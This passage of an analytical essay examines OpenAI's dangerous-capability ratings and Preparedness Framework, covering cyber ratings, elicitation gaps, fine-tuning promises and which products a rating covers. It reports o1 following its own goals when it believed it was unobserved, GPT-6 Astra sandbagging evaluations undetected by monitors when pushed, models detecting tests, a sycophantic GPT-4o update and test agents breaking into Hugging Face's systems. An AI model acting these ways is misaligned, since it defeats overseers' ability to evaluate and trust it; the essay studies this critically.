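Still, two targets are not "many", and OpenAI doesn't say which of the two definitions Astra meets. Irregular's results are also mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It also solved nine of ten CyScenarioBench challenges, seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex solved none. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

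Someone determined to rate Astra below Critical could have quoted those last results and the word "many", but OpenAI generalised from a few very impressive successes. That was sensible, since a model that can break into an up-to-date browser and an operating system within two days each can probably break into other things. The conclusion still went somewhat beyond what OpenAI had observed.

### The instruction to halt development

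For Critical models, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Yet OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

OpenAI did stop some of its work, partly because agents running one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in the summer. The agents were using an unreleased model other than Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

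For Astra, OpenAI paused only activities that didn't meet its new security requirements. It isolated the places where the model runs code, limited the model's internet access, encrypted its saved copies, and set up automatic monitoring of everything it did with tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activities it covers.

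OpenAI's account of the release doesn't use the word "halt". The most natural way to reconcile that account with the framework's instruction to halt is to read the instruction as applying only until safeguards have been specified. OpenAI specified them in August, let work that complied with them continue, and then judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". On this reading, the framework forbade developing a Critical model without knowing how to protect it, but never forbade releasing one.

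This reading is fair but has problems. OpenAI had already concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical. When it couldn't rule out High in GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated the model as High. If it had done the same with Astra, it would have treated the model as Critical from 7 August and stopped all development until it had settled on the new standard. Instead, it let compliant work continue while it was still drawing up the requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development", as the framework required, but the word in the framework was "halt".

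Outsiders also can't easily check whether the safeguards meet a Critical standard, because the 2025 framework describes a High standard but no Critical one. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and in September it was still rating Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical.

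Stein-Perlman raised this weakness in 2025 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He objected that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In terms of the formula, OpenAI never said how large r has to be. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. These refusal rates aren't estimates of r, because other protections can catch what the model lets through, and a patient attacker can look for the kinds of request that work. The value of r matters far more for a Critical model than for one that might be High, because both p and L are larger.

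### Self-improvement, the last category to reach High

OpenAI took longest to rate a model High in self-improvement. It treated all the models below as High in biology.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February | High (precautionary) | Below High |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July | Treated as High | Below High |
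| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical | High |

In February, OpenAI wrote that it could "rule out High" in self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex. This wording comes from the precautionary rule, but the evidence was thin. OpenAI reported only two tests, the changes to its own code and the 20 problems that had delayed its projects, and it had used both for GPT-5. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessors on one and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on the other.

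OpenAI has since dropped both tests. The GPT-6 Astra card explains that models were nearing the maximum score on the coding test, and that some of the 20 problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. Failing an unsolvable problem is not evidence that a model lacks ability, so part of the evidence that ruled out High in February should not have counted. The same is true of part of the evidence from GPT-5's 2% score on the 20 problems.

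For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used newer tests. The most informative was a debugging test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this was below its indicative threshold for High but doesn't say where the threshold is, so we can't tell how far short Astra fell.

Astra also did better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, although OpenAI notes that this doesn't show Astra could design and run training at the largest scale. As before, none of the tests measured how much Astra helps OpenAI's researchers.

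Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. The High rating wasn't very surprising after GPT-6 Astra's debugging score. If OpenAI kept the same bugs and threshold, the new model needed to fix at most nine more bugs than GPT-6 Astra to reach the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High self-improvement from those included only for information, which should make it easier to see what the rating depends on.

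Comparing the burden of a precautionary High rating with the harm it would prevent gives little guidance in this category. As with GPT-5, the rating would add almost nothing to what the biology rating already requires, so the added burden and the harm prevented are both close to zero. The rating would mainly be useful as a warning that AI research may be about to speed up, and that warning is more valuable if the rating is based on a measurement than if it is a precaution.

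### Objections to rating by precaution

Once a company treats its models as High, it no longer needs to find out whether they are. Biology is the best example. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, and 14 months later it was still treating GPT-6 Astra as High "precautionarily". Astra passed three of four written tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful.

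On one of the three, the test of tacit knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold. Its score reached 90% only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Counting refusals this way is prudent when the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but OpenAI learns very little from it about what the model knows. Testing a version trained not to refuse would have measured that more directly.

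OpenAI can reply that it hasn't stopped measuring. It says further laboratory studies with people may still change the High rating. It has also moved much of its effort to testing for the next level, Critical, with four tests of whether a model can predict the results of unpublished or withheld biological experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. This is the inability argument applied one level higher, and it has the same weaknesses. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and for three of the four tests it says setting a threshold was difficult.

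The objection has little force in cybersecurity, where OpenAI spent the weeks after 7 August testing Astra on harder targets and replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding. Biology may be different because a laboratory can safely let a model attack a copy of a browser but can't let a novice try to make a pathogen. A precautionary rating in biology could therefore last a long time, even if OpenAI tests as well as it can.

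The complaint about uneven treatment is harder to answer. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, yet it ruled out High in self-improvement on the basis of two poor tests. Different costs and harms could justify different cut-offs, but OpenAI has not published any, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose its standards carefully or was cautious where that was convenient.

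Precaution also hinders people who have done nothing wrong. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it warned that they would create "more friction than we ultimately intend". The safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks that have no obvious connection with hacking. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

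In cybersecurity, safeguards can also make people less safe. If a hospital's security team can't use the best model to find a flaw, the flaw may still be there when an attacker arrives with some other tool. OpenAI therefore gives vetted defenders more access than everyone else. After GPT-5.3-Codex, it required people who often used the model's riskier security functions to verify their identity to keep them, and for Astra it planned to widen defenders' access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This lowers c without giving up much of r, provided that OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers and that attackers don't take over the defenders' accounts. Safeguards that hinder defenders less are easier to justify for a model that may turn out not to need them.

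## Did the tests draw out all the models could do?

OpenAI can deal with uncertainty about what a model can do by treating it as High or by testing it better. There is good evidence that its tests sometimes missed abilities the models had.

A below-High rating requires an upper bound on what a model can do, but test results give only a lower bound. OpenAI acknowledged this in the o1 card and again months later in the 2025 framework. The o1 card said that better prompts, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), longer attempts and different supporting software might bring out more. In studies with human participants, using the model for weeks or months might also have effects that a short test misses.

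The elicitation gap is the number of extra points a determined misuser could get out of the model, beyond the score OpenAI measures. On this test, the model is below High only if its measured score plus the gap is less than the score OpenAI would expect from a High model. Suppose OpenAI would expect a High model to score 60%, and this model scores 40%. A rating below High is right if the gap is 10 points and wrong if it is 25, and OpenAI can't tell the size of the gap from the measured score alone.

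OpenAI can shrink the gap by working harder at elicitation. It can also leave a safety margin by rating a model below High only if the model falls short of s by more than the largest plausible gap. Or it can forecast how much more capability people will draw out of the model while it is in use, and prepare safeguards before they do. Both the margin and the forecast require an estimate of g. The obvious way to estimate g is to try several elicitation methods on the same model and see how much the score changes.

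OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, includes an example scenario like this. The company's testers discover a much more effective way of prompting, then project that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are in place.

The o1 card also argues that because tests are limited, it is important to release models step by step and watch what people do with them. This makes some sense for a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, since the company can restrict it later. But OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks only capabilities whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. By the time OpenAI learned from use that a model had such a capability, the harm might already have happened.

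### Ordering DNA and finding a genome

The clearest sign that the tests missed some of the models' abilities is in the o1 card, in a table that had little influence on the rating. OpenAI gave its models a computer and asked them to do jobs that a human laboratory assistant would do. The tasks included finding a virus's published genetic sequence in a public database, ordering DNA from a supplier, and working with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. Some models used OpenAI's own supporting software, and others used a web-browsing system built by Ranger, a software-testing company.

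| Model | Supporting software | AlphaFold | Finding the sequence | Ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | Not stated | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ranger | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Ranger | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| o1-mini | Ranger | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| o1-preview | Ranger | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| o1 | Ranger | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| o1-mini, with or without safety training | OpenAI's | 0% | 0% | 0% |
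| o1-preview, with safety training | OpenAI's | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview, without safety training | OpenAI's | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o1, with or without safety training | OpenAI's | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The safety-trained o1-preview found the sequence every time, and the version without safety training never did. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, not to search a database, so the second version very probably had the ability too and failed for some other reason, perhaps trouble with the tools. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

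OpenAI relies on the version without safety training to show the worst case. That version doesn't refuse, but its training differs from the released model's, so it may do worse at some tasks and understate the worst case. The only safe policy is to test both versions and use the higher score.

The results for ordering DNA are just as odd. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, and o1-mini, a smaller one, completed the task every time, while o1 never did. It's hard to believe that o1 was too weak for it. o1's score for finding the sequence also fell from 83% to 17%, apparently because of Ranger's software.

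OpenAI concluded that models "cannot yet automate biological agentic tasks". That is fair for the AlphaFold task, where the best score was 10%. But on each of the other two tasks, a model in the table succeeded every time, and someone misusing the models would choose that one.

OpenAI describes these figures as success rates over ten attempts, but no number of successes out of ten gives 17% or 83%. Those figures would fit one and five successes out of six. The column headings instead label them as the chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

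None of this makes o1 look much more dangerous, because a person can download a public sequence or place an order without AI, and OpenAI rated o1 Medium in biology on other evidence. The table matters because it compares several models and set-ups. If OpenAI had tested only the version of o1-preview without safety training, that model's score of zero would have made it look as if the model simply couldn't do the task.

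### Failures that may not count

o1 also did worse than o1-preview on the hacking challenges, most clearly at the college level, where it solved 13% and o1-preview 25%. OpenAI says the gap is largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. If so, o1's score partly measures how well it coped with the test's instructions, and a patient attacker could rewrite those.

METR saw the same problem on a larger scale when it tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 on long software and research tasks. According to OpenAI's summary, o1 at first appeared to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted its supporting software slightly, for instance by having the model generate six options at each step and choose one. With this change, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, had done with the basic software.

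Even after this improvement, METR judged that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, with causes such as misusing the tools METR had provided. This was one reason METR did not consider its result a good upper bound.

In an invented example, a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and 42 of its 60 failures (70%) are spurious. If better software turned half of those 42 into successes, the score would rise from 40% to 61%.

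METR gave other reasons for its doubts. The model had solved a reasoning task that METR had seen no public model solve, so its abilities seemed uneven. METR also didn't know what format o1 had learned to use for tool commands. OpenAI did know, so its tests should have suffered less from this. But for o1's autonomy tests, OpenAI used a "simple tool harness" that it had written for o1-preview and o1-mini. For the software-bug test, it used publicly available software because o1 didn't support running code or editing files. These were reasonable ways to get a score, but a misuser could build something much better.

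### Trying again

Someone misusing a model can also repeat an attempt until it works. If a model has a chance p of success on each try and the tries are independent, it has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of succeeding at least once in k tries. A 1% chance per try becomes about 11% over 12 tries and 63% over 100. So a model could fail most of the challenges in OpenAI's hacking tests, which usually allow 12 attempts, and still be useful to someone willing to run it 100 times.

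GPT-4o's score on OpenAI's coding interview rose from 63% with one try to 95% with 100. The formula can mislead here because it assumes the same chance of success on every problem. If GPT-4o had had a 63% chance on each one, it would have reached 86% with two tries and over 99% with five. The 5% it hadn't solved after 100 tries were probably beyond it. An average score usually combines problems that a model nearly always solves, some that it solves occasionally, and some that it will practically never solve.

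Wallace and colleagues allow for this in their study of gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, by replacing k in the formula with k^α. The exponent α is 1 if the attempts are independent and smaller if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. With α at 0.5, 100 tries count as only ten independent ones, so a model with a 1% chance per try has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 63%. When they fitted the formula to gpt-oss's hacking results, they estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

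They point out that a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine. Against a live system, hundreds of failures would be likely to attract attention. Retrying also works only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a beginner with 100 different answers to a laboratory question can't easily tell which is right. Taking the most common answer didn't improve gpt-oss's score on the test of tacit biological knowledge.

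Repeated attempts cast more doubt on below-High ratings in cybersecurity than in biology. In self-improvement, how much doubt they cast depends on the task. OpenAI counts only single attempts on SWE-bench Verified because an engineer fixing a bug may not know which of ten solutions is correct. But a researcher trying to speed up a training run can time all ten and keep the fastest.

### The promise to train models for misuse

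OpenAI promised in 2023 to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" as part of its search for the "worst known case". It planned to run these tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

Training a model to stop refusing is only part of drawing out what it can do. A version that never refuses will answer a question about a pathogen as well as it can, but it has had no extra training on such questions. OpenAI promised to provide that training, as a serious misuser with access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might do.

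OpenAI has disclosed a lot about the first kind of training and little about the second. OpenAI says in the o1 card that it used custom training, supporting software and prompting "where relevant", but the only results it labels as fine-tuned are GPT-4o's in the table above. It doesn't say what that training was for.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies which skip such tests underestimate their models' risks. Adler called OpenAI's promise to run them "truly laudable" and noted that no other leading company had made one as strong, but could not tell from the public reports whether OpenAI was keeping it. One commenter recalled warning in 2022, as a team began work on dangerous-capability tests, that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became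 an important part of them.

Another commenter objected that nobody can test the most capable version of a model at release, because people haven't built it yet. That is true, and a good reason for a safety margin. But, as someone replied, companies sometimes already have specialised versions of a model in-house and don't seem to test those either.

OpenAI largely dropped the promise in April 2025. In the new framework, it says it will tailor its elicitation to the access it expects misusers to have, and it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do "if the weights will be released". In its list of changes, OpenAI presents the new section as more detail about elicitation and doesn't mention dropping a commitment. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on that list because it is incomplete. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing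 its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025), but was happy overall that the company had updated the framework.

The closest thing to a reply from OpenAI is the framework's reasoning about access. People who use a model through ChatGPT can't retrain it, so a test of a retrained version may exaggerate what they could do. Under the framework, letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights can also require new tests.

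This is a decent argument, but it has two gaps. First, the framework requires strong security controls for High models, so a model that OpenAI wrongly rates below High may be easier to steal, and a thief can fine-tune it. Second, fine-tuning is a useful test even if nobody misusing the model would ever do it. If a little training makes a model much better at hacking, the model probably already had most of the ability, and next year's prompts and software might bring it out without any training.

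### What OpenAI did for gpt-oss

OpenAI did much more for gpt-oss because, once it was released, anyone could retrain it and OpenAI couldn't take it back. Wallace and colleagues tried to find the "ceiling for adversarial misuse". They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to retrain gpt-oss as such an attacker might.

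OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, OpenAI then trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist questions to practise on. The model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI made more practice material for that. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking challenges and kept professional challenges for the final test.

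In biology the training raised the scores a lot, partly because the model had stopped refusing. In cybersecurity it made almost no difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and the trained one didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

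An inability argument needs this kind of evidence. If several different methods barely change a score, the gap g is probably small, at least for anyone using similar methods. OpenAI published no comparable evidence for the hacking abilities of GPT-4o, o1 or o3.

Still, the model often failed because it mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. METR had treated some failures of this kind in o1 as spurious. Wallace and colleagues treated them as real limits, because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in using tools. Which view is right depends on how easily an attacker could fix these failures. A program that keeps track of time limits is easy to write, and XBOW's experience with GPT-5 suggests that good supporting software can make a model much better at hacking.

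The researchers acknowledge that they may not have drawn out everything the models could do. Their training set was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their supporting software was simple, and an attacker might add back some of the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the hacking results as probable lower bounds.

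OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One urgent recommendation it didn't adopt was to use the best of several attempts in all the evaluations. OpenAI expected little further gain from this. The reviewers' advice still improved the tests. For example, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, which it also used for GPT-5.

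The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss was below High in biology and cybersecurity. On elicitation, that conclusion has better support than the one on o3. In biology, the researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse but had no such specialist training. The comparison is cautious because it may overstate gpt-oss's ability relative to o3, which might have done better with the same training. But it also means that OpenAI published only a lower bound for o3, the stronger model, even though it published a serious attempt to find the upper limit of gpt-oss's ability.

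OpenAI may have done more testing than it published. The gpt-oss card mentions in passing that the reviewers received information about benchmarks OpenAI had previously run on a "maliciously fine-tuned" o4-mini, a model it kept on its own servers. So OpenAI could run this kind of test on a model that outsiders couldn't retrain, and apparently had done so at least once.

### Models that recognise a test

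The problems so far are accidents, and more effort tends to fix them. Sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose, would be harder to deal with because better tools and extra attempts wouldn't help much.

OpenAI's o1 sometimes acted differently when it thought it was being tested. Apollo Research put it in situations designed to provoke scheming. According to OpenAI's summary, in 37% of them o1 followed its developers' goals when it believed it was being evaluated, but followed its own when it believed it was in real use with little oversight. This was a change in behaviour rather than a drop in a capability score, and trouble with tools and instructions more likely explains o1's poor results elsewhere.

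The 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a research category. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find a test method that overcomes this or to use "a conservative upper bound" on how the model would have scored. The framework doesn't explain how to calculate that bound. Fine-tuning might help, since training that rewards success makes it harder for a model to keep hiding an ability. That is another reason to have kept the 2023 promise for models whose weights OpenAI doesn't release.

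In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so the finding doesn't show that Astra tended to do this on its own, and it otherwise behaved better than its predecessor. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Detecting an evaluation may not lower a model's performance, and may even raise it.

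OpenAI's findings that GPT-6 Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement depend on low scores, which a model can get by deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. Sandbagging doesn't cast doubt on the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser.

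## What exactly does a rating cover?

Even a perfect test is evidence only about the model tested. To rate a product, OpenAI has to assume that what it released is the same, or nearly the same, as what it tested. That assumption can be wrong if OpenAI trains the model further after the test, updates it after release, gives it new tools, or combines it with other models.

The tested version and the released product don't have to be identical. OpenAI often tests a version without safety training, which it never releases. A below-High rating requires only that the released product is no more capable than the version OpenAI tested, so some mismatches are harmless. For example, OpenAI ran GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests with the model set to write at greater length than developers could choose at launch. If this affected its scores, it probably raised them.

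### Near-final models

The o1 that OpenAI tested was "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning a late checkpoint with safety training. OpenAI warned that the released model's scores might differ because of its final parameters, its system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model) and other factors. That month, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the card was not about the o1 OpenAI had released.

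That objection is fair as a description of the scores, but it matters less for the ratings that had a wide margin. o1 failed most of the professional hacking challenges, so a last round of training is unlikely to raise it to High in cybersecurity. In biology, where o1 had already beaten the median expert on one test, a small late improvement could matter more.

Some of OpenAI's persuasion results for o1-preview don't isolate the effect of late training on a score. OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint in September 2024 and reported results for the deployed checkpoint in December, but it had also switched to a newer GPT-4o. Where GPT-4o was the opponent or the point of comparison, either change could explain a difference in scores.

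Readers can't tell from OpenAI's warning whether there was a mismatch. OpenAI gave nearly the same warning about deep research, even though it described one of the versions it tested as "the final launched deep research model".

OpenAI was sometimes even less precise with model names. The o1 card reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses" as deceptive, but the responses came from o1-preview. This figure did not affect the ratings, but a reader who skipped the description of the method would attribute it to the wrong model.

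### Updates under the same name

OpenAI published GPT-4o's ratings in August 2024 and kept changing the model afterwards. In December, a later version wrote more persuasive political messages than o1. OpenAI says this version takes more data about users' preferences into account.

The case for o1's Medium persuasion rating relies partly on a comparison with a later version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI had rated Medium. This weakens that part of the case, because OpenAI didn't compare the two versions and the later one may have been more persuasive. Training on what people prefer could plausibly have that effect. The later version was probably still Medium, because the original had only just reached that level and was far from High.

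In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to agree with and flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed the system prompt of the version that remained. Sycophancy has little to do with making weapons, but the episode shows that an update can change a model in ways OpenAI doesn't want and still reach the public under the same name.

Updates also affect comparisons between models. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says that it scored the latest versions of older models such as o3, and that these scores may differ slightly from those at launch. So when OpenAI described GPT-5 as comparable to o3 in hacking, it may have been using a slightly different version of o3 from the one it had judged below High in April.

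### Models with tools

OpenAI gave deep research its own training on top of an early version of o3, so the Medium ratings for deep research in February and the assessment of o3 in April each covered only the system being rated. The two systems also had different tools at first.

Tools can matter more than training. The GPT-5 card reports that o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly without the web on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The ChatGPT agent card reports that o3 answered 95% correctly with the web. Browsing gives the user far more right answers without adding to the facts the model knows. Readers who see that "o3" is below High need to know which tools OpenAI had in mind.

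OpenAI avoided this problem with ChatGPT agent by treating "this launch" as High in biology. That wording covers the model together with its browser, terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. The wording fits because the product's main advantage over o3 was finding and combining sources.

But the conditions at launch can change. OpenAI switched off the agent's memory and limited what its terminal could download, mainly to stop malicious websites from hijacking it, and said it might revisit both restrictions. Relaxing them wouldn't affect the biology rating, which was already High, but it could give the agent a useful new tool that raises its other ratings to High. The product can also change without an announcement, as apparently happened when the agent began answering differently partway through SecureBio's tests.

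### Several models behind one name

GPT-5 is harder to rate because a user's question may go to any of several models. A router picks one based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needs and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once users reach their usage limits, smaller versions answer instead. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models, so the same question might go to different models in August and October.

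The table lists the models OpenAI names when explaining the High treatment in biology, and the models it names when describing the automatic monitors that block dangerous biological content.

| Model | Use | Named as High in biology | Named as covered by the monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Harder questions | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | The same model with more computing power per answer | Yes | Yes |
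| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Takes over from gpt-5-thinking at the usage limit | No | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | A small, fast model for developers | No | No |
| gpt-5-main | Most questions | No | No |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Takes over from gpt-5-main at the usage limit | No | No |

OpenAI's wording isn't consistent, either. In the card's introduction, it treats "gpt-5-thinking" as High in biology, but in the biology section it treats "this launch" as High, which might mean everything in the table. Its cybersecurity verdict covers the whole "gpt-5 model series". On self-improvement, it says only that gpt-5-thinking didn't meet the High thresholds.

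OpenAI seems to have considered gpt-5-main too weak to be High in biology, which is plausible because it presents the model as the successor to GPT-4o, not o3. On a set of difficult health questions, gpt-5-main scored 25.5%, compared with 31.6% for o3 and 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking. But OpenAI doesn't make this argument, and the text of the card has no dangerous-capability results for gpt-5-main. By August, OpenAI was also treating a model that roughly matched o3 in biology as High, so being somewhat weaker than o3 was no longer enough to rule out High.

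The gap matters more because gpt-5-main refused less reliably than gpt-5-thinking in a test that used known jailbreaks to ask for help with non-violent crimes. It gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5%. OpenAI may have put the biology monitors on gpt-5-main as well, but it doesn't say so in the card.

If someone testing OpenAI's safeguards gets a dangerous answer in ChatGPT and can't see which model wrote it, they can't tell whether the protections for a High model failed or the answer came from a model not treated as High. Developers who use OpenAI's API don't have this problem with the thinking models, because they choose one by name.

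If OpenAI rated each model separately, the router would hardly matter, because every model it could choose would have its own rating. Rating the system as a whole would also work, provided OpenAI gave every model in it the protections required for the most dangerous one.

OpenAI moved towards covering the fast models in May 2026, when it first treated an Instant model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as High. It did so in both biology and cybersecurity. The biology scores alone hardly required the High treatment in biology, since the model scored below the other models compared on TroubleshootingBench and below OpenAI's indicative threshold.

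The safeguards tests suggest that covering a weaker model can still be worthwhile, because it can depend more on the protections around it. On a deliberately difficult set of biology requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant by itself gave an acceptable answer only 48% of the time, compared with 81% for the slower GPT-5.5 Thinking. With the monitors, Instant's score rose to 92%. These results don't show how gpt-5-main would have done in 2025, but they are a good reason to ask whether it had monitors.

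### Which releases OpenAI has to assess

The 2025 framework has a rule about which releases need an assessment. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", if an existing Safeguards Report doesn't already address the risks at that threshold. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
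- any system that acts on its own and substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a major change to how people can use an existing model, such as a significant new feature or the release of its weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (a distilled model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model)

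"Plausible chance" is a suitably low threshold. The exception for risks that OpenAI has already addressed is also reasonable, since a company that has built safeguards for a High rating in biology can reuse them on its next model without first proving that the model needs them. But with this exception, the rule requires fewer new assessments as OpenAI builds more safeguards, so readers may learn less about what each model can do.

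The example about incremental updates is circular. OpenAI has to assess an update if the model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly, but it needs some kind of test to detect the rise. A few quick general tests might be enough, although the framework doesn't require them.

In a footnote, OpenAI adds that if it has found a model to be below High, versions it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures". (Quantizing compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely.) The exemption doesn't apply if there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly, or if the original model was rated High.

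This is sensible for quantized models, because compression rarely makes a model better, but fine-tuning is often meant to improve a model at something. A smaller model also isn't necessarily weaker at every dangerous task. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini beat gpt-5-thinking on the simulated networks, and o1-mini beat o1 at ordering DNA, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it distilled either mini model.

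A series of exempt models could also approach the threshold through small improvements. OpenAI cited this danger when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. The exemption would be safer if OpenAI always compared each new version with the last fully tested model, not just with the version before it.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally, but it doesn't require OpenAI to publish a decision that a model needs no assessment.

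### GPT-4.1

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, the same month it rewrote the framework and launched o3. Whether the new rule would have required an assessment of GPT-4.1 depends mostly on what "frontier model" means. OpenAI doesn't define the term, but gives o1 and o3 as examples.

The case for leaving GPT-4.1 out is that OpenAI had tested o3, its frontier model that month, and judged it below High in every category. GPT-4.1 was generally weaker, so it had little chance of being High in any of them. Requiring a full report for every such model would take time away from testing models that might be dangerous.

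The case for including GPT-4.1 is that "generally weaker" doesn't mean weaker at everything, as the smaller models show. OpenAI also believed its strongest model was on the cusp of High in biology. If so, a somewhat weaker model could still have a plausible chance of reaching High, which is all the rule requires. The footnote would exempt GPT-4.1 only if OpenAI had derived it from a model already found to be below High.

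The framework requires OpenAI to publish results only for "major deployments", another term it leaves undefined, so the missing system card doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the assessment. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4.1 and decided that the release wasn't major, decided that the framework didn't cover it, or failed to do an assessment it should have done. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened from the missing card alone.

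OpenAI could have cleared this up for GPT-4.1 in a paragraph, as it later did for GPT-5.5 Instant in one category, self-improvement. OpenAI explains that it didn't run the self-improvement tests on GPT-5.5 Instant because the model was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general tests, and that it considers the model below High. This is an inability argument, and readers can see what it relies on and disagree with it.

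### What an unambiguous rating would specify

A rating would be much clearer if OpenAI identified the exact version of the model it applies to. The table of SecureBio's results in the GPT-5 card already does something like this, with labels such as "gpt-5-thinking July 13". OpenAI would also need to say which tools and settings the rating covers, and whether it applies to one model, a product, or every model behind a product's name.

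If the tested version differs from the released one, OpenAI should explain why the released one is unlikely to be more capable. If it didn't test a model at all, it should name the tested model whose rating it relies on. It should also say which changes would make the rating out of date, such as further training or access to a new tool.

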